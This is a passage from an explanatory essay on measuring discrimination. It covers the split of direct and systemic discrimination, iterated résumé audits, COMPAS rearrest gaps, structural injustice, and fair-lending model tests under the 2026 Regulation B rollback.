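The lender treats identical files identically, so an auditor who compares people with equal work histories finds no gap. But among equally reliable people, the lender approves 70% in group J and 50% in group K, and the whole 20-point gap is systemic. The equal opportunity metric uses this second comparison, but an auditor can't calculate it from the lender's data because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid.

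The formula for splitting total discrimination comes from a working paper that Bohren and colleagues issued in 2022 and revised in December 2023. An approval rate depends on the records people have and on the rule the lender applies to them. Among equally reliable people,

total = (J's records, J's rule) − (K's records, K's rule)

direct = (J's records, J's rule) − (J's records, K's rule)

systemic = (J's records, K's rule) − (K's records, K's rule)

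where each bracket stands for an approval rate. The rate for J's records under K's rule is hypothetical, and it cancels out when the last two lines are added, so

total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

The race-blind lender applies the same rule to both groups, so direct discrimination is zero and all 20 points of total discrimination are systemic. Suppose instead that the lender learns applicants' race and turns down one in ten members of group K who have the two years of work. It then approves 45% of group K's reliable repayers and still approves 70% of group J's, so total discrimination rises to 25 points. If the lender applied K's rule to group J, it would approve 63% of J's reliable repayers. Direct discrimination is therefore 70 − 63 = 7 points, and systemic discrimination is 63 − 45 = 18 points.

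The split changes slightly if the calculation starts from K's records instead. The lender would have approved 50% of those records under J's rule, which gives 5 direct points and 20 systemic ones. Neither starting point is more correct, and Bohren and colleagues also offer the average of the two splits (here 6 and 19). Anyone who publishes such figures should state which version they used.

American law has dealt with this kind of harm since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma for transfers to better jobs. White and Black employees with the same schooling had the same chance of a transfer, so a comparison of people with equal education would have shown no disparity. But Black employees were less likely to have a diploma, partly because of discrimination in the schools. The Court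 cited 1960 census figures showing that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

The Court ruled against the company because the diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the jobs. Bohren and colleagues treat the policy as systemic discrimination without any direct discrimination. A simple impact ratio of 12 / 34, or about 0.35, would have flagged the policy, but it couldn't have settled the case because the Court also had to decide what made an employee qualified.

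### Choosing whom to compare

Bohren and colleagues use the term "reference qualification" for the standard by which people count as equally qualified, and illustrate it with an imaginary clinic. A nurse takes each patient's medical history and writes it up. A doctor then reads the file and decides whether to recommend screening for bowel cancer. Three economists study whether race affects the recommendations.

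One economist gives the doctor matching files for Black and white patients and finds that the doctor recommends screening slightly less often for white patients. A second has patients give the nurse matching answers and finds that white patients get slightly more recommendations, because nurses describe their histories in more serious language. A third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds that white patients get far more recommendations. Black patients are less likely to know whether their parents or grandparents had cancer, because their families had less contact with doctors.

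All three are right about the comparison they made. Each comparison starts from an earlier point than the one before, so it includes discrimination that was treated as a plain fact about the patient in the previous one.

The same thing happens with the race-blind lender. Suppose 1,000 people in each group began adult life with the same schooling and family money. Employers then paid group K less, so its members have less to fall back on, and only 600 of them now repay reliably, compared with 800 in group J. For simplicity, suppose that none of the unreliable repayers has two years of steady work.

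| People the auditor compares | Approved, group J | Approved, group K | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with two years of steady work | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Reliable repayers | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Everyone with the same start in life | 56% | 30% | 26 points |

The middle row is equal opportunity, and the bottom row is demographic parity. The legal doctrine of disparate impact is closest to the middle row, because it allows an employer or lender to act on differences that matter to the business. Arnold and colleagues' study of bail in New York also belongs there, because they compared defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

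The 20-point gap in the middle row has what Bohren and colleagues call an informational source. Group K's reliable members are as good a risk as group J's, but their work histories make them look worse. Group K also has fewer reliable members, and this difference has a technological source, meaning that earlier discrimination changed the quality the lender cares about.

With a perfect test of reliability, the lender would satisfy equalized odds, but a 20-point gap would remain between people who had the same start in life.

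Decision-makers can correct for some flaws in their information without collecting anything new. If police stop and charge Black people more readily, a Black defendant will have a longer record than a white defendant who poses the same risk, and a judge who knows this can discount the record. But the judge would then treat identical records differently by race, which is direct discrimination in the opposite direction. Discounting doesn't help when the information is less precise for one group. An employer whose test was designed for men needs a better test for women, because lowering the pass mark would admit weak candidates along with strong ones.

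Poor information about candidates can harm the best ones most. Chicago Booth's *We've Been Underestimating Discrimination* describes a hiring experiment in which recruiters recommended 64% of men and 36% of equally qualified women, and managers saw test scores only for recommended candidates. Managers hired fewer than one in five low scorers of either sex, but among top scorers they hired nearly half of the men and only a quarter of the women.

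The December 2023 working paper includes an experiment on the technological source, in which two companies paid participants for their effort. One company paid members of one group less for the same effort. Participants who expected this chose to work less hard, so the other company also paid them less, though it didn't directly discriminate against anyone.

No formula determines which reference qualification a researcher should use. If a woman took a flexible job because people had taught her from childhood to put family first, a researcher could count the effect on her later pay as systemic discrimination or exclude it as a result of her own preference. Bohren and colleagues call this an open debate and ask researchers to state their choice. That is good advice, but two researchers who follow it can still report very different amounts of discrimination at the same employer.

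### The iterated audit

Ferrara describes audits of algorithms for discrimination as experiments that control the factors that may influence a decision. In the standard version for hiring, researchers send employers résumés that are identical except for the names. This measures direct discrimination well, but not discrimination that happened before anyone wrote the résumé.

Bohren and colleagues' "iterated audit" adds a third set of résumés. Set A has distinctively white names. Set B has the same contents as set A but distinctively Black names. Set C also has Black names, but its contents reflect the discrimination Black applicants faced at an earlier stage. Comparing A with B measures direct discrimination, B with C measures systemic discrimination, and A with C measures the total.

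Bohren and colleagues based the earlier discrimination in their experiment on a 2003 study by the sociologist Devah Pager. In that study, employers moved forward with 34% of white applicants for entry-level jobs, but only 14% of equally qualified Black applicants. The team therefore gave entry-level experience to two of the six résumés in sets A and B, and to one of the six in set C. Each of the 208 hiring managers they recruited rated four résumés from 1 to 10 on how likely they would be to hire the applicant. To encourage honest answers, the team used the ratings to match the managers with real job seekers.

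| Comparison | Gap in rating | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Total (A and C) | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Direct (A and B) | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Systemic (B and C) | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The total gap is 19% of a standard deviation, and most of it appears to be systemic. Sets B and C differ in only one of six résumés, so the figures imply that a line of experience was worth about 2.3 points on the ten-point scale.

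The experiment is less conclusive than this suggests. The systemic estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The estimate for direct discrimination is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.5, which includes a gap as large as the total. The team ran the study in May 2022 but registered it only in February 2023, according to *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit* (Imas, 2023), so the registration couldn't commit them to an analysis in advance.

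The managers marked inexperienced applicants down even though they knew that Black applicants had less experience partly because employers had turned them away. They knew this because the team had told them about Pager's findings.

A further experiment in the working paper tested whether people can correct for a bias they know about. The researchers randomly assigned "workers" to two groups and had them count zeros in tables. "Recommenders" then guessed how many tables each worker had solved from a signal that was, on average, one table too high for one group and one too low for the other. "Evaluators" made their own guesses from the recommenders' assessments. Both earned money for accuracy. Recommenders who knew a worker's group and exactly how the signal was biased corrected only part of the error, and informed evaluators made no significant correction. Prejudice can't explain this, since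 the groups were arbitrary. The team suggests outcome bias, the tendency to attribute a result to the person instead of the circumstances.

### Repeated hiring and recommendation letters

The published article reports two different field experiments. The figures below come from the manuscript that Bohren and colleagues (2024) dated October 2024.

In the first experiment, researchers sent fictitious applications to car-industry firms across the United States. Some applicants had no work experience, and others had one earlier job at a similar firm.

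| Share who got a callback | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% |
| One earlier job | 31% | 27% |

An auditor who sent only experienced applicants would have found a 4-point gap. Employers discriminated far more against beginners, and being turned away as a beginner keeps someone from becoming an experienced applicant.

How much this matters later depends on how many jobs there are. The team found a median of eight local openings in the industry. They also surveyed 107 hiring managers, who estimated that 55% of callbacks to beginners and 71% of callbacks to experienced applicants lead to an offer, with no significant difference by race.

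Suppose, as a simplification, that everyone applies for all eight openings and each application succeeds or fails independently. A white beginner has a 25.6% × 55% = 14.1% chance at each firm, and so a 1 − 0.859^8 = 70% chance of at least one offer. A Black beginner has a 45% chance. Now suppose both apply for eight new openings, with experience only if they found a first job. About 82% of white applicants and 62% of Black applicants get an offer. If Black applicants had as much experience as white applicants but employers still treated them as they treat Black applicants, the figure would be 71%. So about 11 points of the 20-point gap are direct and 9 are systemic.

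This agrees with Bohren and colleagues' own result that measuring only direct discrimination misses nearly half of the total at the median number of openings. The systemic share is smaller at both extremes, because few people of either race get a first job when there is one opening, and nearly everyone does when there are 40. The researchers conclude that efforts to reduce discrimination against beginners would do the most good in places between these extremes.

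The team chose car firms because they had the largest racial gap in an earlier study, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other industries. The difference between how employers treated beginners and experienced applicants is also statistically weak, significant at the 10% level but not at 5% in a sample of about 1,000.

Earlier research had found that both people and language models describe men and women differently in recommendation letters. In the second experiment, the team gave a language model résumés that were identical except for a male or female name and had it write a letter for each. The letters for men tended to mention initiative and leadership, while those for women more often praised diligence and communication.

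The team then ran an iterated audit with 296 managers who hire for technical and scientific jobs. Set A had men's names and letters written for men. Set B had women's names and the letters from Set A, with only the names and pronouns changed. Set C had women's names and letters written for women. The gaps below are percentages of a standard deviation, and a positive number means that men did better. The direct gap is the total gap minus the systemic part.

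| | Likelihood of hiring | Expected wage |
|---|---|---|
| Total (A and C) | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Direct (A and B) | 2.0 | −11.3 |
| Systemic (B and C) | 26.6 | 42.7 |

Almost all of the disadvantage to women came from the letters. When the letters were the same, managers treated women about as well as men and expected to pay women slightly more. Neither direct gap is statistically significant.

The team scored each letter for words about ability, leadership, independence and being outstanding, but the scores explained very little of the gap in hiring or wages. An auditor who relied on them to check the letters would have wrongly found no problem. The experiment shows that managers respond to differences in wording that are hard to identify. It can't show how much damage letters by human referees do, because a language model wrote all the letters in the study.

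### Rearrests among people with the same COMPAS rating

Other people's decisions can also affect a defendant after he is scored. COMPAS rates him soon after arrest, and for years afterwards landlords decide whether to house him and employers whether to hire him. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, look for signs of this in the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute. They followed 8,690 Black and white defendants for up to 39 months after release, stopping when the police arrested them again, they returned to custody for another reason, or the data ended.

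Within each COMPAS category (low, medium and high risk), the researchers compared how quickly the police rearrested Black and white defendants. Suppose white defendants make up 52% of the low-risk people still free, and the police rearrest 100 low-risk people over the next few weeks. If race made no difference within the category, about 52 of the 100 should be white. The researchers used the log-rank test, which adds up the differences between actual and expected rearrests over time. They stopped counting people who returned to custody without a new offence, for example after missing a probation meeting, from the time they returned.

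Checking for a gap at every point in the follow-up creates many chances for a false positive, so the researchers randomly reshuffled the race labels within each category 2,000 times and recorded the largest deviation each time. They declared a gap only where the real deviation was larger than about 95% of those largest deviations.

In the first months after release, the researchers found no significant gap between Black and white defendants' rearrest rates in any risk category. Among people rated low risk, a gap became detectable 270 days after release. Black defendants were eventually rearrested at a rate up to 6.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same rating. The finding held when the researchers compared people with identical scores on the 1-to-10 scale. It also held when they tried to weaken it by moving a tenth of the low-risk Black defendants and a tenth of the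 medium-risk white defendants into other categories.

The evidence became strong enough on day 270, but a small gap could have existed from the first week and gone unnoticed until there were enough rearrests. The lack of a significant gap in the other categories is also weak evidence of equality, because those categories contain far fewer white defendants. In the raw counts, Black defendants were rearrested more often there too, by about 4 points in the medium category and 3 in the high one.

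To explain this gap, Han and colleagues assume that race does not itself affect how soon anyone reoffends once the risk rating and a person's circumstances are fixed. If that is true and the rating captured everything else that mattered, Black and white defendants with the same rating would have the same pattern of rearrests. They don't, so something outside the rating must be affecting them. Unequal access to housing, work and social support is a plausible cause. The researchers cite a study in which encouraging people to use support services after release reduced rearrests, most of all among Black participants. In another study, living in a deprived neighbourhood increased reoffending mainly among people at low individual risk.

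The test can't identify the cause. Few criminologists would have believed its null hypothesis, which is that nothing outside the rating directly affects when people are rearrested or return to custody. "Circumstances" covers everything from a lost job to a police patrol, and Han and colleagues accept that heavier enforcement after release could contribute. If it does, some of the gap would be a difference in arrests, not behaviour. The rating may also leave out relevant facts about the defendants. After adjustment for the demographic details and charges in the data, Black defendants in the low-risk category still had a 25% higher rate of rearrest at any given time, but the data contain little else about defendants' lives.

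### Structural injustice and who answers for it

A fairness metric can also miss injustice that doesn't depend on anyone discriminating. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Iris Marion Young imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She can't find anything affordable near her job, so she spends her savings on a car to commute from further away. When she finds a flat, the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. Nobody in the story breaks the law or singles Sandy out, yet she may become homeless. Young calls this structural injustice, in which many people following ordinary rules and pursuing their own interests can together keep some groups at constant risk of deprivation while giving others more options.

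Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022) that current fairness metrics don't account for structural injustice. These metrics are based on theories about how to distribute a good, such as loans, among the people who want it. Iris Marion Young was concerned with the processes that left some of those people poor or insecure before they applied.

The four statistical criteria use only outcomes, group membership, and decisions or scores, so they can't show whether group K defaults more often because employers excluded it or because its members are younger.

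This criticism is less convincing when applied to statistics in general. Bohren and colleagues could attribute about half of a gap to earlier discrimination, using data on two rounds of hiring and some causal assumptions. But even their method would find no systemic discrimination in Sandy's case, because systemic discrimination in the 2024 manuscript has to begin with someone's direct discrimination in another decision, and nobody discriminated against Sandy.

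Researchers also disagree about what it means to change only a person's race. An experimenter who swaps the name on a résumé changes what the manager perceives but keeps the rest of the applicant's life the same. As Han and colleagues note, Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart argued in 2021 that treating race as a cause one can manipulate overlooks its social meaning. If being Black in America partly consists of how schools, employers and police treat a person, researchers cannot cleanly separate the effect of race from the effect of that treatment. Han and colleagues respond by limiting their claims to perceived race, which seems reasonable for a study of what decision-makers do.

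A lender can object that it didn't run the schools or set the wages, so it can't answer for all of this. If it tried to make up for unfair treatment by employers by approving people who were unlikely to repay, many would default and end up worse off, while the employers would pay nothing. Young agrees with much of the objection. She distinguishes blame, which requires fault, from responsibility for changing unjust processes. Everyone who takes part in those processes shares this responsibility and can meet it only by acting with others. Martha Nussbaum replied in the book's foreword that people who keep neglecting this responsibility must at some point deserve blame, because otherwise they could ignore it without consequence.

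*Griggs* suggests a more limited answer. The Court held Duke Power responsible for requiring a diploma that had nothing to do with the work, but not for North Carolina's schools. By that standard, the race-blind lender should be held responsible for the 20-point gap among equally reliable people if it could accept other evidence of reliability, such as rent payments. The lender has much less power over the gap that would remain between people who had the same start in life, because employers had already left fewer members of group K reliable.

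## Lending: what approval ratios leave out

For almost fifty years, American lenders had a legal reason to look for other evidence of reliability, such as rent payments. Regulation B, the main federal rule on credit discrimination, held them to the disparate-impact standard until July 21, 2026. The tests that lenders developed under that standard are probably the longest-running fairness checks on algorithms anywhere, and they mostly examine the decision to approve or refuse a loan.

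### How lenders test a credit model

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about these tests. Lenders usually start by removing model inputs that state a protected characteristic or closely track one. They then test the results of the models that affect customers most directly, such as those that approve loans or set prices. Except for mortgages, lenders generally don't know their applicants' race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses.

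Two common metrics are the impact ratio on approvals and the standardized mean difference (SMD), which compares scores before the lender applies a threshold. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) notes that the SMD has precedent in credit. In this invented example, a lender approves anyone who scores at least 640, and each score stands for a thousand applicants.

| | Scores | Average | Approved |
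|---|---|---|---|
| Group L | 600, 620, 650, 660, 670, 680, 690, 700, 710, 720 | 670 | 80% |
| Group M | 560, 580, 600, 645, 645, 650, 650, 655, 655, 660 | 630 | 70% |

The impact ratio is 70 / 80, or 0.88, which passes the four-fifths rule. The SMD divides the gap between the averages by the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure of how widely they vary:

SMD = (630 − 670) / 40.7 = −0.98

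Statisticians often call a standardized mean difference (SMD) above 0.8 or below −0.8 large. The impact ratio doesn't show this difference because everyone the lender approves in group M scores only just above the threshold. If the lender raised the threshold to 650, the ratio would fall to 50 / 80, or 0.63, while the SMD would stay the same. But the SMD also includes scores far from the threshold, so two groups can have equal average scores and very different approval rates.

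Regulators never prescribed a fairness metric, so lenders have had a lot of freedom in choosing their tests. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that their institution compared a model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if it didn't make the old gap worse. By that standard, the old gap was acceptable whatever had caused it. Another lawyer's firm often didn't test ordinary models at all, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change.

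### The search for a less discriminatory model

A disparate-impact claim traditionally has three steps. The borrower shows that a policy harms a protected group disproportionately, the lender answers that the policy serves a business need, and the borrower can still win by showing that the lender refused a less discriminatory alternative. Many lenders therefore searched for such alternatives before anyone sued.

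Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed relied on "drop-one" analysis. The lender removes one input, retrains the model, checks whether the gap between groups has narrowed, and repeats this for every other input. This method suits simple models best, because a complex model can often reconstruct a missing input from the others. A few firms instead built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best.

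No one ever settled how much performance a lender should give up to use a less discriminatory model. Official guidance quoted in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) variously required an alternative to be "equally effective", "approximately equally effective", or just able to serve the same purpose with a less discriminatory effect. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes three tests lenders use. They may require the alternative to come within one or two percentage points of the current model, fall within the current model's margin of error, or beat an earlier version of the lender's system.

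These tests can produce different results for the same model. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. None of the original models used sensitive characteristics. The impact ratio below is for a marginalized subgroup defined by ethnicity and social class.

| Model | AUC | Impact ratio |
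|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a simple, interpretable model) | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Model with adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict people's group from the first model's predictions, and trains the first model to make this harder. A lender already using the neural network would lose 2.7 points of AUC by switching to the debiased model, so it would reject the switch if it accepted a loss of at most 2 points. A lender using logistic regression would gain 3.1 points and a much better approval ratio. Reweighing, another method, gives some past applicants more influence in training so that group and outcome are no longer linked. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points.

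If the lender approved 80% of other applicants, raising the ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 would raise the subgroup's approval rate from 54% to 68%. That is a real gain with very little loss of accuracy. But the ratio leaves out the new loans' interest rates and sizes, and anyone who never applied. It also doesn't show whether the extra borrowers could repay, which matters because defaulting would damage their credit scores.

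American lenders have been slow to use such methods. Both methods use group membership in training, and many lenders fear that this counts as direct discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment. Black and colleagues think that fear is mistaken. Many firms don't let the people who build a model see applicants' race or the results of the fairness test. One engineer said developers were told to change the model without learning what was wrong with it.

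Even when the search finds a fairer model, executives can reject it and accept the legal risk. Some firms allowed no loss of performance. Two interviewees thought this inconsistent, because the same firms let a model's performance slip by several percent over time before retraining it.

### From hearing about a loan to defaulting on it

The next table covers 1,000 people in each of groups L and M who want a mortgage and could repay one. The approval rates are the same as before. In this example, the lender charges 6% to borrowers with scores of 670 or more and 8% to the rest. Given the scores above, group L pays an average of 6.5% and group M pays 8%. The other figures are also invented.

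| Stage | Group L | Group M |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 600 | 300 |
| Approved | 480 (80% of applicants) | 210 (70% of applicants) |
| Average interest rate | 6.5% | 8% |
| Average loan | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Total lent | $96 million | $31.5 million |
| Offered easier terms after missing payments | 60% | 40% |

The impact ratio uses only the second row, so it is still 0.88, although group M gets a third as much credit and pays more for it. A 30-year loan of $150,000 costs about $150 a month more at 8% than at 6.5%.

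If a lender opens no branches in Black neighbourhoods and doesn't advertise there, the few Black people who do apply may be unusually well-off, so its impact ratio could look excellent. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a pilot study that used matched pairs of testers to look for unequal treatment in small-business lending. Consumer advocates cite the study as evidence that lenders discourage some groups, but the Bureau warned against generalizing from it to the whole market.

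The best-known evidence on price is *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, by Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace. They studied mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which take on the risk of default for much of the American market. The fee for this guarantee depends on a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. The lender therefore pays the same fee for two borrowers in the same cell of the grid, so if one is charged a higher rate, default risk can't be the reason.

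The 2019 working paper "Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era" found that Latino and Black borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing. On a $300,000 mortgage, 7.9 basis points is about $240 a year. The paper also estimated that lenders turned down 740,000 to 1.3 million minority applicants because of discrimination from 2009 to 2015. Algorithmic lenders, which approve loans online without a loan officer, did not discriminate in approvals, but they still charged minority borrowers more, which an auditor who checked only approvals would have missed.

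People still quote the working paper's estimate that the price gap was about 40% smaller at algorithmic lenders than at traditional ones. But the version published in 2022 found similar gaps at both kinds of lender for mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller gaps at algorithmic lenders only for some government-insured loans. It estimated that the gaps cost minority borrowers more than $450 million a year.

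Interest rates alone can mislead as well. Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo, in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021), also counted fees and "points", which are upfront payments that buy a lower rate. In their sample of government-insured loans, minority borrowers paid higher rates but fewer points, and the two differences cancelled out. Lenders offered everyone the same combinations of rates and points, but borrowers chose differently, perhaps because some had less cash. So it isn't clear how much of the gap in rates is discrimination by lenders, though a borrower who takes the higher rate because she has no savings still pays more every month.

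Salespeople's discretion can also raise the price of a loan. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* describes the CFPB's cases against the car-finance arms of Honda and Toyota, which let dealers add a markup to the interest rate. The CFPB found the policies discriminatory and proposed alternatives that would have reduced the companies' revenue. An approval ratio wouldn't have shown this discrimination, because the affected customers had all received loans.

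Price gaps can widen after the loan begins. Kristopher Gerardi, Lauren Lambie-Hanson and Paul Willen found in 2021 that about 6% of Black mortgage borrowers and about 12% of white borrowers refinanced between January and October 2020, when rates were falling.

*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) points out that lenders can also discriminate by setting lower credit limits or demanding more guarantees. An applicant who asks for $200,000 to buy a house and gets $150,000 usually counts as approved, even if she can't buy the house. In 2019, some customers complained that the Apple Card gave wives much lower limits than their husbands. New York's financial regulator examined nearly 400,000 applications and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Spouses who share all their money can still have very different credit files, for example if their cards and loans are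 all in one spouse's name.

After a default, a lender may offer new terms, sell the debt or go to court. ProPublica reported in 2015 that courts in the St. Louis, Chicago and Newark areas had issued debt-collection judgments twice as often in mostly Black neighbourhoods as in mostly white ones, even after accounting for income. Differences in wealth could explain some of this, since people with savings can settle a debt before it reaches court. But two borrowers with the same default on record may have suffered very different losses, and the usual metrics count both defaults the same way.

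### Who gains from better prediction

Better models may not shrink these gaps. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tarun Ramadorai and Ansgar Walther predicted default on about nine million American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013, first with a traditional logistic model and then with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. The random forest was more accurate, but it lowered the estimated risk for roughly 65% of white and Asian borrowers and only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

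The team then simulated a market in which lenders compete using each model. With machine learning, slightly more people got loans. The gap in approval rates between groups narrowed a little, so a lender that tracked only its impact ratio would have reported progress, but the gap in interest rates widened.

The researchers found that most of the change came from the random forest's greater flexibility in relating risk to ordinary facts such as income and credit score. Little of it came from the model predicting people's race from the other data, so removing proxies for race, which is where lenders usually start, would not have done much.

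Part of the problem is the credit data. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson used the credit records of about 50 million Americans to compare how well credit scores predict default for different groups. Scores were 5% to 10% less accurate for minority and low-income borrowers than for others. The main reason was thin credit files, which contain few past loans or payments, rather than the design of the scoring models.

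Suppose a lender starts by assuming that a new customer will miss 20% of payments, and gives this assumption the same weight as ten recorded payments. Its estimate for any customer is then

(2 + payments missed) / (10 + payments recorded)

Someone with five payments on record and none missed gets 2 / 15, or 13%. Someone with fifty payments and none missed gets 2 / 60, or 3%. If the lender refuses anyone above 10%, it turns down only the first customer. If thin files are more common in one group, that group will have more refusals like this. The impact ratio would fall, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was greater risk or missing information.

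Blattner and Nelson estimate that the disparity in approval rates would fall by about half if credit scores were equally precise for everyone. Thin credit files are therefore a better target than most changes to the algorithm, but filling them is expensive because somebody has to collect records of rent and utility payments. Lenders also rarely learn whether the people they refuse would have repaid, so thin files tend to stay thin.

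Unequal treatment of equal applicants seems to account for less of the racial approval gap than it used to. A 2025 study by Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo used detailed data on mortgage applications, including recommendations from automated underwriting systems that don't consider race. Differences in credit scores, debts and other recorded risks explained most of the gap in denials. About 1–2 percentage points remained, and at least some of that reflected risks missing from the data. These results are encouraging about loan officers' decisions, but they don't explain why credit scores differ between racial groups.

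Lenders could bring back unequal treatment by handing decisions to language models. Donald Bowen, McKay Price, Luke Stein and Ke Yang (2024) gave several models real mortgage applications and randomly varied the stated race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with otherwise identical applications. In their main test, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to avoid bias closed the approval gap but only reduced the gap in interest rates. A bank that tested this fix only on approvals would have missed the remaining gap in rates. Newer models may behave differently.

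### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which bans discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction. From 1977, the regulation stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", a test for disparate impact, to apply to credit. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a final rule that deletes this statement and adds that the Act does not provide for the test. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

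In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB bases its main argument on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). In 2015, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to people's state of mind, if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, which the CFPB reads as a ban on intentional discrimination.

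The 1977 regulation was based instead on congressional reports. In a 1976 report, a Senate committee said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. The Bureau replies that a committee report can't override the law's text. It adds that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to consider race, which may be unconstitutional, and that it may burden developers of AI models that could expand access to credit.

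The strongest objection comes from the same 2015 decision, in which the Court also applied disparate impact to the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans, although that part has no wording about effects either. The Bureau answers that closely connected provisions of that Act do point to effects, while nothing in ECOA does. This is a serious answer, but the Court explained so little of its reasoning that the decision could support either side. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. The Ninth Circuit held in 1982 that it does, and two other appeals courts have assumed so without deciding.

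The Bureau's worry that lenders will take race into account has some basis, because a few firms use estimated race to choose among finished models. But most of the lenders Black and colleagues studied worked hard to keep information about race from the people building the models, even when this made the models harder to fix.

The Bureau received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Neither case appears to have had a ruling by early December.

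The suit also challenges two other changes that affect who applies. The old regulation banned lenders from discouraging people from applying, and Rouzer writes that this had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they placed branches or advertised. The ban now covers only words and images that the lender knew, or had reason to know, would make people expect worse treatment because of a protected characteristic. An advertisement that encourages one group can't count as discouraging everyone else. The new rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for "special purpose credit programs", which serve people who would otherwise be denied credit.

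### What lenders must still check

Disparate impact still applies to mortgages, because the Fair Housing Act covers them and the CFPB can't change that Act. For car loans, credit cards and most small-business loans, protection depends more on state law. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that keep strict rules. A borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA itself and ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept that reading.

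Regulation B still bans direct discrimination at every stage, including debt servicing and collection. It also bans neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected characteristic, but only if the lender designed or applied them with the intention of favouring or harming a group. So a lender that scores people by neighbourhood in order to exclude Black borrowers violates the regulation, but a lender that carelessly uses an identical model does not. An impact ratio can't distinguish the two lenders. The old standard didn't require that distinction, because either lender could have lost a case if a fairer model would have served the business as well.

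Private lawsuits may not be enough to keep lenders testing. Black and colleagues found that lenders worried much more about routine examinations by regulators than about lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". But federal regulators have largely stopped pressing the issue. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission ended its disparate-impact enforcement in August 2026, after the CFPB had said in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases based only on statistics.

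One commenter on the rule expected banks to keep their testing programmes because states and private plaintiffs can still sue them. That may be right for large mortgage lenders. But some lenders that wanted to keep testing asked the Bureau to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race for this purpose. The Bureau declined, saying the subject was too detailed for a regulation, and a cautious lawyer could take that as a reason to stop testing.

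The old standard never required equal approval rates, and *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* reported in 2022 that nobody had successfully used disparate impact to challenge credit scores. In practice, the standard mainly led many lenders to measure the gap and look for a better model before using one. Outsiders can still do some of this measuring for mortgages, since federal law requires lenders to publish data on individual loans. Small-business lending will be harder to check because a separate rule of May 1, 2026, summarized in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, removed prices and reasons for denial from the data that those lenders must report.

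## What happens when a metric becomes the target

Lenders measured their approval gaps mainly to find out whether they had a problem. If a regulator, a manager or a training algorithm rewards a smaller gap, people can shrink the number without fixing the problem. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

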